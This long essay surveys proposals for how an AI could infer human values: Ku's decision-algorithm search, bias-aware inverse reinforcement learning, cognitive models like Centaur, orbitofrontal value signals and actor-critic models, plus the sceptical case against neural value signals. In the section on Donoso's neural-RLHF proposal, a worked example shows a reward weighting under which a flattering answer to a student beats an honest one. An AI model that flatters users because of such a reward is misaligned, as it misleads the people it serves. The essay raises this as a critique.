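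Grouping states by H alone fails because 100 and 110 both count as hungry, but one leads to hunger and the other to a full stomach. A two-state rule must give "hungry" a single successor, which will be wrong for two of the four hungry states. Watching the animal wouldn't reveal this error, because an animal left to itself soon becomes hungry exactly when a pellet arrives. Hunger and fullness then alternate forever, as the two-state rule predicts. The rule fails only if someone hides a pellet, which is why Ku needs a causal model instead of a record.

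The condition doesn't choose a level by itself. The full eight-state description passes, because every system implements its own transition function. Grouping by F alone also passes, since F alternates whatever the other switches do. Lumping all eight states together passes trivially. (Philosophers dispute whether the condition excludes much at all if the map can be as contrived as one likes.)

It also doesn't supply the names. We naturally take H as wanting food and F as believing that food is there. Someone could keep the same four groups and arrows but take H as loathing food. On that reading, the animal eats whenever it has a chance to do what it hates. To reject that reading, Ku has to add a claim about what beliefs and desires are for.

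### How the score sets the level

Among the algorithms that pass, Ku chooses the one that best meets four further criteria. It should compress the brain's transition function as much as possible. Its credences should obey the laws of probability and fit the causal models it represents. It should be instrumentally rational, choosing what serves its utility functions of both orders. And it should be ambitious, which means explaining as much as possible with the decision algorithm. Ku doesn't specify a level at which to search, such as neurons or whole persons, so the level of description depends on which algorithm best meets the criteria.

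We can still work out whether each criterion favours finer or coarser descriptions. Compression mostly favours coarser ones. In the toy brain, a table giving the successor of each of the eight states takes 24 bits, at three bits per entry. The four-state table takes 8 bits, the table for F alone takes 2, and a description that lumps all the states together takes none. If only length mattered, the best description of the animal would be an empty one. The next best would mention the pellet but not the hunger, so it would contain a belief but no want.

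A more ambitious search, by contrast, favors a more detailed description because it predicts more. The description by F alone predicts one switch out of three, the description by H and F predicts two, and the full description predicts all three. A very ambitious search would therefore try to include K, and would have to interpret it as some mental state, perhaps a memory of whether the animal has been hungry an odd or an even number of times. Yet nothing the animal does depends on that memory. Much of what goes on in a human brain is presumably housekeeping of this sort, which an overly ambitious search would misinterpret as beliefs and desires.

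Preferring descriptions that make a person coherent and rational can favor either a coarser or a finer level. A description fine enough to capture every slip in someone's reasoning will include credences that violate the laws of probability, while a coarser one can omit the slips and attribute a more coherent mind. But sometimes adding detail removes an inconsistency. A woman who prefers wine to water in the evening and water to wine in the morning has contradictory preferences until the description includes the time of day. In the extreme, adding detail this way would make her a new and perfectly rational agent every minute, and the description would lose nearly all its compression.

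The level therefore depends on how the score trades off these criteria and on what the algorithm has to compress. Ku's summaries differ on the second point. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the algorithm has to best compress the brain's "behavior", while the later outline refers to the brain's causal transition function. If behaviour means bodily movement, an algorithm can ignore most of what happens in the brain, and the search will tend to end near Dennett's intentional level. If every internal transition counts, the search will tend to end at a lower level. Ku has described the work as a scaffold in which others might replace any component, and changing what the algorithm has to compress could change the resulting values.

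Nobody can run the search on a real brain. Ku believes that only one part of it is uncomputable: Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Ku would replace this with a finite approximation, and thinks the remaining computation could be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The approximation may matter because it can miss a short description and overstate the length, just as Dennett's wasteful code hid the bars among the noisy dots. The size of this error may also differ between levels.

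### Bias or taste

Ku would have an AI serve a person's rational utility function rather than their present preferences. This is the utility function the brain's decision algorithm would reach if it made more optimal decisions and avoided unrelated distortions of value. To find it, the AI simulates every possible continuation of the agent. It gives a continuation more weight if it is likely, if it better satisfies the agent's own higher-order criteria, and if it remains recognizably the same agent. A social welfare function then combines the results across people.

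A commenter on the outline objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in value that doesn't come from satisfying higher-order decision criteria. Whether a change of taste is a distortion therefore depends on how it came about. If a woman stops liking opera because she once got food poisoning at a performance, her values have been distorted, assuming she has no standard that endorses changing them for such a reason. They haven't been distorted if she stops liking it after deciding that her sister needs the money she spends on tickets.

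Only someone who can find the standards inside the person and separate them from everything else can give that reply. Ku relies on this separation when comparing the proposal with one that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2012, which extrapolates from a simulation of the entire person, biases included. Ku thinks it cleaner to understand the process of normative reasoning and extrapolate from that. But in the discussion of the 2019 outline, Ku had already given up a plan to extract the higher-order criteria and work on them directly, because the brain seemed too messy, and had replaced it with simulating many continuations. Ku's method therefore also has to simulate people, and it excludes their biases only to the extent that the weights do.

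### Biases and the cost of thinking

Other researchers assume a kind of decision procedure and infer its settings from people's choices. Methods for inferring rewards often assume that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This works if errors are random, but systematic errors look like preferences. Suppose Nadia books an early swim every evening and stays in bed on nine mornings out of ten. Fitted to her mornings, the noisy model assigns the lie-in a value ln 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than the swim, and does not explain the bookings.

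Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) included the bias in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this line of work as using Bayesian inference to identify biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, together with the agent's preferences. A simple hyperbolic discounter values a reward *r* that is *t* hours away at *r*/(1 + *t*). If Nadia's reward is 6 for the lie-in, which starts when the alarm goes off, and 10 for the swim an hour later, then ten hours before the alarm she values the lie-in at 6/11, or about 0.55, and the swim at 10/12, or about 0.83, so she books the swim. When the alarm goes off, she values the lie-in at 6 and the swim at only 5, so she stays in bed. The model explains both choices without any change in the underlying rewards of 6 and 10.

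This is a clear improvement, but the method finds only the biases that someone thought to include. Later researchers have added more, such as those from planning in a hierarchy of goals. Whoever uses the method must also decide whether a bias belongs to the planner or to the values. If we say that Nadia really values the swim more, we treat the discount curve as part of her planner. We could instead say that she simply cares more about the present, which counts the curve among her values and fits her choices equally well. Ku would look for a higher-order standard by which Nadia herself rejects the curve. The record of bookings and lie-ins doesn't contain one, although asking her might reveal it.

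Tom Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman hoped to derive biases instead of listing them. The subtitle of their *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2015) places their approach, resource-rational analysis, between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. At the computational level, one looks for the best solution to a problem, while in resource-rational analysis one looks for the best solution a mind can reach when its computations are limited and use up time and other resources.

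For example, suppose a shopper is choosing between two phone plans, one of which would save her £20. If she picks without thinking, she has an even chance of getting the cheaper plan. Each minute of comparison halves her chance of error, and she values her time at £2 a minute. Her expected net gain is £13 after one minute, £13.50 after two and £12.75 after three, so she should stop after two and accept a one-in-eight chance of picking the wrong plan. An observer who overlooks the value of her time will take her errors as a sign that she doesn't care much about money.

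To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to know how much she values a minute of her time and how much a minute of thought improves her choice, and neither is easy to infer from her choices. Someone who cared half as much about both the money and the minutes would stop thinking at the same point. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a different difficulty. The approach could in theory explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in ancestral environments, but it would have to assume that human goals are roughly the goals of evolution, which they certainly aren't. They also think the approach would be extremely hard to carry out.

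There is some evidence that cognitive limits explain which procedures people use. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025), researchers trained artificial networks on a task that people had also done. Networks without constraints learned an optimal strategy that people didn't use. A processing bottleneck pushed them towards a hierarchical strategy, and limits on working memory affected how much they relied on counterfactuals. The network with all the limits that the researchers had inferred from human behaviour matched people best. But the analysis also suggested that the supposedly distinct algorithms may lie on a continuum, with a neural system's position depending on its task and constraints. If so, the procedure from which an AI was to read someone's values may change with how busy that person is.

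### Procedures learned from choices

On 2 July 2025, *Nature* published two papers in which networks learned to predict choices without a theorist first writing down the procedure. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) stayed closer to the aim of finding that procedure. A recurrent network carries numbers from one trial to the next, updates them after each outcome, and turns them into probabilities for the next choice. Ji-An and colleagues used so few numbers, often between one and four, that they could plot what the network was doing.

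The animal subjects were monkeys, rats and mice choosing between two actions whose chances of reward switched without warning. The networks predicted the choices better than over 30 classical models, including ideal Bayesian observers. Two units were enough for the monkeys, and four for the mice in the hardest task. In three human tasks, each with between 918 and 1,961 participants, networks of 5 to 20 units did best, but even networks of two to four units beat classical models with the same number of variables.

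When a network has one unit and chooses between two actions, its state is effectively the log odds of choosing one over the other. A graph can then show how much each outcome shifts the log odds from any starting value. These graphs showed varying learning rates and a state-dependent tendency to repeat choices, both of which the classical models had missed. One would hope to find such details if there is a procedure behind the choices.

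The method needs a lot of data. A network fitted to one animal began to outperform the classical models only after 500 to 3,000 trials, while the people in these tasks had done 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all the subjects, then trained a small network for each subject to imitate the large network's predictions for that subject. In one task this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. It also lets data from the group influence the model of each individual, which helps when the person is typical but is risky when an AI is looking for the values that make them unusual.

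The other paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), uses a larger model to cover a broader range of experiments. The team took Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. When predicting choices by participants who weren't in its training data, the resulting model, Centaur, outperformed specialized cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its average negative log likelihood was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialized models and 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur gave a typical actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialized models.

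Centaur also predicted human choices in new tasks better than cognitive models did. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships in one experiment's cover story, it scored 0.51 and a cognitive model scored 0.61 (lower is better). In a gambling task with three options, a number absent from its training data, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialized model scored 0.98, hardly better than guessing. Binz and colleagues also checked whether Centaur was simply good at predicting any sequence of moves. In economic games, it predicted 64 per cent of human responses correctly, but only 35 per cent of those from an artificial agent whose overall statistics matched the humans'.

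None of this requires Centaur to choose as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing behaviour implies sharing the mechanisms behind it, and suggests that hidden regularities in the dataset may contribute to Centaur's success. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises prediction as explanation, but credits Centaur with a large, unified body of data and with sparing researchers the work of designing a model. Skipping that work is a drawback for someone who wants to read values, because designing a cognitive model includes stating which variable is the preference, and nobody has done this for Centaur's billions of parameters.

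Researchers have begun to use Centaur more modestly, as a measure of how much there is to explain. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a method for refining a small, readable model of one task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. But two readable models might both predict this well using different variables. Centaur's scope is also still a poor match for reading one person's values because its dataset, as its developers acknowledged in the 2024 preprint *Centaur*, neglected experiments with information about individual differences.

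### What prediction leaves open

Ji-An and colleagues have the best evidence that a good enough prediction can identify the algorithm. They simulated agents with known strategies and fitted the tiny networks to the agents' choices. The best network predicted those choices as well as the true model did and had the same number of variables. So their method can recover how many quantities an agent with a simple strategy tracks and how outcomes change them.

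Classical reinforcement learning models treat those quantities as the values of actions, while Bayesian models treat them as beliefs about which state the world is in. Both kinds of model take the same inputs and give the same type of output. The shape of the updates can favour one over the other, but a single number that rises when the left lever delivers juice and falls when it doesn't could be a liking for the lever or a belief that it will deliver juice. An AI that mistook the belief for a liking would keep supplying the lever after it had stopped delivering juice.

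Another limit would remain even with more data. The experimenters decided what counted as reward, and the networks receive that reward as an input on each trial. Ji-An and colleagues therefore learn how a subject pursues juice or points, assuming these are what matter. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they fix the reward and infer the planner, but reading values requires inferring the reward too.

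This supports a general complaint that the cognitive level has the least data of its own. We can observe what people do and record from their neurons, but we only infer the steps of the procedure in between. If many procedures fit both the behavioral and the neural data, a claim about someone's values at this level will depend a good deal on which models the theorist prefers.

The complaint is fair as far as choices go, but the cognitive level lies between two observable levels, and evidence can come from both. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe how the problem a system has to solve narrows the search for its algorithm from above, while knowledge of its hardware narrows it from below by ruling out procedures the hardware couldn't run. Timing helps too. If two children give the same correct sums but one takes longer when the second number is larger, she is probably counting up from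 the first. In Alice's case, a delay that grew with the difficulty of the cards would suggest that she was calculating odds.

Timing needs careful handling, however, because a system can predict how long people take, at least in general, even when nobody has matched its steps to a person's. Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for response times with a fit of 0.87, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for the specialized models and 0.75 for the untrained Llama. Timing is more informative when an experimenter picks a task on which two particular procedures would take different times.

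A more radical objection is that people may have no decision procedure to find. Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* (2026) reports the view of the cognitive neuroscientist James that decisions are "defined on too abstract a level for the goals of cognitive neuroscience". He compares talk of decisions to saying that a university took certain actions during a campus protest, which leaves out the meetings of officials and the phone call to the state police. His model for human decision-making is a wall-following robot with a few simple sensory and motor modules.

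An abstract description can be right for some purposes. A student who wants an apology from the university has a claim against the institution, whoever made the decision. But his example raises a serious problem for this view of values. If the minutes showed that one official wanted quiet, another wanted to go home and a third misheard the question, the university's procedure would contain no aim behind its action. The same could be true of a person. Ku's search would still return the best-scoring algorithm for such a brain, with a utility function in it, just as a straight line of best fit exists for any scatter of points. An AI would have to check how good the best score was, and how far ahead of the next, before it treated that function as what the person values.

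## Reading values from neural circuits

Neuroscientists have found many single neurons whose firing rises and falls with how much an animal wants the thing in front of it, most famously in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. Such neurons would be surprising if talk of decisions were only a loose way of describing the brain. On the circuit-level view, signals like these carry a person's values, and an AI should read the values from these signals instead of inferring them from choices or from a theorist's model of the decision procedure.

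### Drops of juice

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known experiment in 2006. Their monkeys chose between two juices, offered in varying amounts, by moving their eyes to the left or right. The experimenters used these choices to work out an exchange rate between the juices. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that picks one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, and so values a drop of grape three times as much as a drop of apple. If value is proportional to amount, every offer can then be measured in drops of apple juice.

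*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of cell found in the orbitofrontal cortex. Suppose a monkey can have one drop of grape, worth 3, or two drops of apple, worth 2, and it takes the grape. An "offer value" cell for apple signals 2, a "chosen value" cell signals 3, and a "taste" cell signals only that the monkey chose grape. If the apple offer rises to five drops, worth 5, and the monkey switches, the first two cells both signal 5 and the taste cell changes state. These three variables explained the activity of the recorded population significantly better than the alternatives the experimenters tried, such as the difference between the two values or their sum.

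The cells' responses did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to get it. This matters for reading values because a signal tied to an eye movement might only reflect preparation for that movement.

In a second study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that a cell for apple juice responded the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. They called this menu invariance. A diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon ought to prefer lobster to salmon. She has to if each dish has a single value that doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, because lobster's value must then be higher than salmon's.

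In experiments at other laboratories, monkeys traded juice against delay and physical effort, and orbitofrontal cells tracked the combined value. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to see pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal activity tracked that exchange too. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered monkeys bundles of two juices. Some neurons responded the same way to bundles that differed in composition but that the monkeys liked equally, and the activity of these neurons predicted which bundle a monkey would choose. Other neurons encoded the components separately.

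### A common currency in people

People have to choose between things much less alike than two juices, such as an evening at the cinema and a game of tennis. That example comes from *The root of all value* (2014), a blog post on a 2012 review of the same name by Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher. Levy and Glimcher pooled recent functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies, which measure blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity, and looked for a region where activity tracks the size of a reward regardless of its kind. They found one low in the middle of the frontal lobe, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, and argued that it represents nearly all types of reward on a common scale that predicts choice. They did not claim that it is the only such region.

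A larger meta-analysis, *The valuation system* (2013), covered 206 fMRI studies. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, mostly rose with subjective value. In another set of regions, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which may mean that those regions respond to anything important, good or bad. The human studies that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review cover a wide range of trade-offs, including money against food, the chance of an electric shock against the number of shocks, and, in hypothetical moral choices, lives at risk against the likelihood of a successful rescue.

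The monkey and human findings only partly agree. The human imaging studies often place the value signal nearer the midline than the monkey single-cell studies do, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that the two areas are only sparsely connected. They list possible reasons for the mismatch, including distorted scanner signals from the central orbitofrontal cortex and imperfect matches between monkey and human anatomy. An AI reading a human value signal would need to know which area to rely on.

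### What a circuit adds to a choice

The best reason to read values from circuits is that they can distinguish between causes that lead to the same choice. In the tiny networks of Ji-An and colleagues, an internal number could have represented either a liking for a lever or a belief that it would deliver juice. Neuroscientists can separate the two by letting a monkey eat as much as it likes of one food and then offering it a choice. The monkey's belief about where that food is stays the same, but it now values the food less, and a normal monkey tends to choose something else. Damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex greatly weakens this shift but leaves working memory and the ability to tell objects apart intact. A cell there whose response falls after the meal is more likely to represent a value than a belief.

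The lesions also show that the signal influences choices. People with orbitofrontal damage are more likely to choose in circles, preferring one food to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Damage should not have this effect if the region merely reflected a decision made elsewhere. But Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also report that monkeys with such damage keep their basic food preferences. So at least some of a monkey's preferences must affect its behaviour by another route, and an AI reading only this region would miss them.

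Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, states that neural recordings can distinguish two models of a person that predict exactly the same choices, provided the models imply different neural signals given those choices and the noise and the link between signal and variable meet certain conditions. If the models imply the same signals, no quantity of recordings will help. Consider two commuters who always take the window seat. One enjoys the view, and the other sits there out of habit, expecting nothing in particular. If every window seat is full and both have to sit on the aisle, the first commuter's brain should show a signal of disappointment and the second's should not.

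Circuits may also reveal values that never lead to a choice or a remark. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai propose that orbitofrontal neurons compute the value of a good whenever it matters to the animal, whether or not it has to choose. People can also distort what they tell an interviewer much more easily than they can change the activity in their orbitofrontal cortex.

However, all this evidence starts from choices. As Padoa-Schioppa and Cai stress, showing that a cell encodes subjective value ultimately requires a task in which the subject trades one thing off against another. Researchers can calibrate the cell's firing against those choices, as they would a thermometer in baths of known temperature, and then use it to measure other values, including ones nobody could measure before. This works only if the relation between the cell's firing and value stays the same.

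The same firing rate can represent different values at different times. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that the slope of an offer value cell's response is inversely proportional to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell uses 20 extra spikes a second to cover whatever range is on offer. When offers run from 0 to 2, ten extra spikes mean a value of 1. When they run from 0 to 10, the same ten spikes mean 5. Some cells also fire less for better offers. The monkeys in the study kept the same preferences when the range changed, so some later part of the circuit must correct for it. An AI comparing a person's response to ice cream on Monday with their response to a car on Friday would need the same correction, or it might conclude that the person cared about both equally.

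### The actor and the critic

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, offers a model of these circuits that separates several things one might call a value. Zhu describes the actor-critic version, in which the critic learns how good each situation is and the actor learns what to do in it.

The critic's number for a situation, or state, *s* estimates the rewards that will follow:

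*V*(*s*) ≈ E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …],

where *r*₀ is the next reward, *r*₁ the one after it, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The expectation assumes that the person will go on behaving as they actually do, which may be far from the best they could do.

The actor holds an action preference *h*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a*, and chooses with probability

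*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*βh*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*βh*(*s*, *b*)), summed over all available actions *b*.

The number *β* sets how sharply preferences turn into choices. When the person acts, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′, the critic computes a prediction error,

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

which is positive if things went better than expected. The error trains both parts. In the simplest case, with a separate number for every state and action, the updates are

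*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *αδ*,

*h*(*s*, *a*) ← *h*(*s*, *a*) + *ηβδ*(1 − *P*(*a* | *s*)) for the action taken,

*h*(*s*, *b*) ← *h*(*s*, *b*) − *ηβδP*(*b* | *s*) for every other action,

where *α* and *η* are learning rates.

Dopamine neurons behave much like *δ*. Zhu simulated a cue that comes ten steps before a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.98. On the first trial, *δ* is 0 at the cue and 1 at the reward. After 300 trials, it is 0.82 at the cue and 0 at the reward, or −1 if the reward fails to arrive. Dopamine neurons in classic experiments show the same pattern of bursts, silence and dips. Zhu therefore treats dopamine as evidence about *δ*, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum about *V*, and other prefrontal signals about how the actor is controlled. The match is best in simple conditioning experiments, and Zhu acknowledges that extending it to richer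 choices is an assumption.

The dopamine signal is a poor candidate for a value. A woman who has a happy lunch with her family every Sunday, exactly as she expects, would produce almost no prediction error when the lunch arrives. An AI that tried to maximize her dopamine bursts would have to keep giving her rewards she didn't expect.

The other three quantities are more plausible, but they can disagree. Suppose Tomas spends his Tuesday evenings either watching television or at choir practice. Television gives him a reward of 3 immediately and nothing afterwards. Choir practice gives him only 1, but he then goes to the pub with friends, which gives him 5. Let *γ* be 0.8 and *β* be 1, and suppose the critic has learned the correct values of the two later states. Because Tomas spent years of evenings at home before joining the choir, his action preference is 2 for television and 0 for the choir.

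| Quantity | Television | Choir | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward, *r* | 3 | 1 | Television |
| Learned value of the state it leads to, *V*(*s*′) | 0 | 5 | Choir |
| Action preference, *h* | 2 | 0 | Television |
| Action preference after two choir evenings | 0.74 | 1.26 | Choir |

The last row starts from Tomas's chance of going to the choir, which is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 per cent. The choir is worth 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 in all, so with that habit the critic's value for a free Tuesday is about 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 5 = 3.24. If he goes to the choir one evening, the prediction error is 5 − 3.24 = 1.76. With an actor learning rate of 0.5, his preference for the choir rises by 0.78 and his preference for television falls by the same amount. With a critic learning rate of 0.1, a second choir evening produces an error of 1.59 and moves each preference by another 0.48. His chance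 of choosing the choir next time is now about 63 per cent, although nothing about television, singing or his friends has changed.

An AI that served Tomas's immediate rewards would keep him at home. One that served his action preferences would keep him at home this week and send him out in two weeks. One that served the learned values of states would skip the practice and take him directly to the pub, because the critic's value for the pub is high.

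The obvious repair is to add the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, which gives 3 for television and 5 for the choir. This total can rank the options differently from the state value alone. If the pub were worth only 2, its state value would still be higher than television's (2 against 0), but television would have a higher total than the choir (3 against 2.6). However, the model doesn't store the total, which appears only briefly as part of the prediction error. The total also depends on Tomas's habits if he has more choices to make later in the evening, because the critic's estimates are based on the choices he usually makes. Telling an AI to read values at the circuit level therefore gives it very little guidance unless someone also tells it which of the circuit's quantities to read.

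### Where alignment writers have looked

Writers on AI alignment have picked different quantities to read as values. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser drew on evidence that the brain has three systems for valuing options that often conflict. One reacts to certain cues by instinct, one repeats actions that were rewarded before, and one plans with a model of the world. He suggested that people may look irrational because all three contribute to their choices. If we would reject the first two on reflection, the planning system might contain something close to a utility function that an AI could use.

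Tomas's preference for television belongs to the system that repeats what has been rewarded, so Muehlhauser's suggestion would explain why we hesitate to call it his real value. But the suggestion depends on what we would reject on reflection, and we can't see that in a circuit. A planning system also needs an estimate of how good each outcome is before it can choose a plan. If those estimates come from the same rewards that train his habits, isolating the planning system will do more to improve how Tomas pursues his goals than to clarify what those goals are.

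Kaj Sotala chose the critic's quantity. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of their value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking of something. (He gives liking priority over wanting, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.)

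He wants to look inside the brain so that people's values can be extended to new cases, which is much the same reason de Font-Reaulx wants to know why people value things. For example, American law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew what people valued about owning land could have seen that a plane far overhead took away little of what they valued.

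Sotala's evidence that affect works like a value function also suggests a problem with reading values from it. A critic passes value back from a state to the states that lead to it, and fear spreads in the same way. A man who is afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about situations in which someone might invite him, and then about whatever might lead to those. By Sotala's definition, his brain has given a negative value to seeing the friends who might invite him. An AI that served this value would help him avoid his friends, when he probably wants help with the fear. To recognize this, the AI would need to distinguish a value that has spread by mistake from one that has spread correctly, and both look the same in the critic.

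In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he began in 2022, Steven Byrnes instead divides the brain into two subsystems. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that supply drives and rewards. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and striatum, builds a model of the world and learns what to pursue within it. A baby's steering subsystem has no concept of justice or of a mortgage. An adult who cares about either has the concept in the learning subsystem, and innate rewards have helped to make it attractive. On this view, an AI that read only the innate circuits would find what shaped a person's goals but miss most of the goals themselves.

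People's attitudes to wireheading, the direct stimulation of reward circuits, support the distinction. Most people don't want an electrode that keeps those circuits running at full strength. One answer in the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* suggests that this is because the brain prunes circuits it doesn't use. The circuits that last tend to be those that lead a person to keep using them, and a life spent on the electrode would leave most of them idle. Another contributor replied that avoiding the electrode might simply bring more pleasure in the long run, because a person attached to one is vulnerable. The first writer then proposed a case in which a machine guarantees the pleasure for good. Many people would still refuse, which suggests that reward itself isn't what matters to them, whether or not the pruning explanation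 is right.

One contributor to the same discussion distinguishes two senses of "human values". The term may mean everything a person wants, or it may mean what they would name as their deepest values if asked, perhaps after time to reflect. The contributor thinks most people use the second sense, but experiments with juice bear almost entirely on the first.

### Training a model on valuation signals

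Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes putting these signals to practical use. Developers already adjust large AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that would earn high ratings. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, would also record the raters' brains as they read. The model would then learn to maximize the average of

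*R*(*x*, *y*) + *αB*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)),

where *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer and *R* is the score that a model of the ratings gives it. The new term, *B*, is a number drawn from a valuation region such as the ventral striatum or orbitofrontal cortex, and *α* is its weight (here a different quantity from the critic's learning rate). The last term discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier version, *π*₀. Since nobody could scan a person reading every possible answer, a second model would learn to predict *B* from the recordings.

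Donoso argues that valuation signals could reveal hesitation, effort and confidence that a rating leaves out, and that some of these signals arise without the rater intending them. Adding scalp electrodes to an ordinary rating session would cost little, but they mainly record activity in the cortex. An fMRI scanner can also measure activity in the striatum, but the rater has to lie still inside it. The paper is theoretical and tests neither method, although it cites a recent success in using scalp recordings to align generated images with people's preferences.

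The extra term might change which answer scores higher. Suppose a student asks whether her essay is any good, and an honest answer scores 1.0 with the raters and 0.2 on the neural signal, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.7. Leaving the last term aside, the honest answer scores higher when *α* is 0.2 (1.04 to 0.94), but the flattering one scores higher when *α* is 0.5 (1.15 to 1.10). The recordings don't determine where to set *α*. A signal that comes from reading an answer may measure how pleasant it is to read, but the student wants an essay that will pass, which the raters could at least take into account.

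Donoso does present the signal as a complement to ratings, and some of the uses in the paper avoid this problem. For example, a rating can be given less weight when the rater's brain activity indicates low confidence. The person still makes the judgement, and the brain data is used only to decide how far to trust it. Zhu would want any such system to state separately what counts as good for its users, because he thinks no neural or behavioural data can settle that.

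### The case against economic values in the brain

All these proposals assume that the brain has a value signal to read. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned this in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), which considers the possibility that the brain does not, by default, represent value on a cardinal, common-currency scale or use such values to choose. On a cardinal scale, the distances between values are meaningful, so grape juice can be worth exactly three times as much as apple juice.

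If someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them as maximizing a quantity, whether or not anything in the person's head corresponds to it. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) traces how the economic axiom of a single common scale led neuroscientists to expect an abstract representation of value somewhere in the nervous system. They then found correlates of value, but these don't by themselves show that the brain computes value, just as a planet's path satisfies equations that the planet doesn't compute.

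Hayden and Niv also draw on research on heuristics, the rules of thumb people often use to choose. A shopper who always buys the cheapest milk, and the nearest carton if two cost the same, chooses consistently without ever weighing price against distance. They propose an alternative account of learning, in which animals learn directly what to do. The actor-critic equations show that this is possible. If we remove the critic and train the actor on the reward instead of the prediction error, it can still learn to choose well, though usually more erratically. Its action preferences would not be economic values. Tomas's preferences of 2 and 0 produce the same choices as preferences of 102 and 100, so they don't indicate how good either evening is.

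If that is how animals choose, the cells that track value need another explanation. They may be responding to salience, or how much something demands attention. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that value and salience rise together when an experiment uses only rewards, because a bigger reward is both better and more noticeable. They separate when the experiment includes punishments, since a painful shock is bad but hard to ignore. Much of the evidence for a common currency came from experiments that used only rewards. But according to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, some orbitofrontal neurons encode both positive and negative values, which is harder to explain by salience.

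*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) goes further and doubts that people have any universal scale of value. It accepts that the same brain regions respond to money, smells, faces and landscapes, but argues that people compare options only by a particular standard, which depends on their goals and current state. The values a region encodes could then be comparable within each decision but have no common unit across decisions. Range adaptation is consistent with this, since the same firing rate stands for different values in different settings.

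The best evidence against the critique comes from experiments that interfere with the neurons. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice choosing between juices. The rate of exchange between the juices then changed erratically, and the choices became more variable. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) applied weak electrical currents to the same region in monkeys, which disrupted the comparison between the juices without altering the value of either offer. Other work has causally linked choices to the offer value cells. These results are hard to explain if the cells merely reflect attention or arousal.

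These results are better evidence against the objection that the signal has no effect on choices than against Hayden and Niv's main claim, because disturbing a region that turned offers directly into actions would also make choices erratic. The detail of the recordings is stronger evidence for values. For example, cells respond alike to equally preferred bundles, and their responses don't depend on where a juice appears. But this independence from location doesn't hold in mice, where Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three groups of cells as in monkeys, except that they were tied to locations in space. Earlier work in rats found that different cells encoded the amount of food and the delay before it, with no sign of a combined value.

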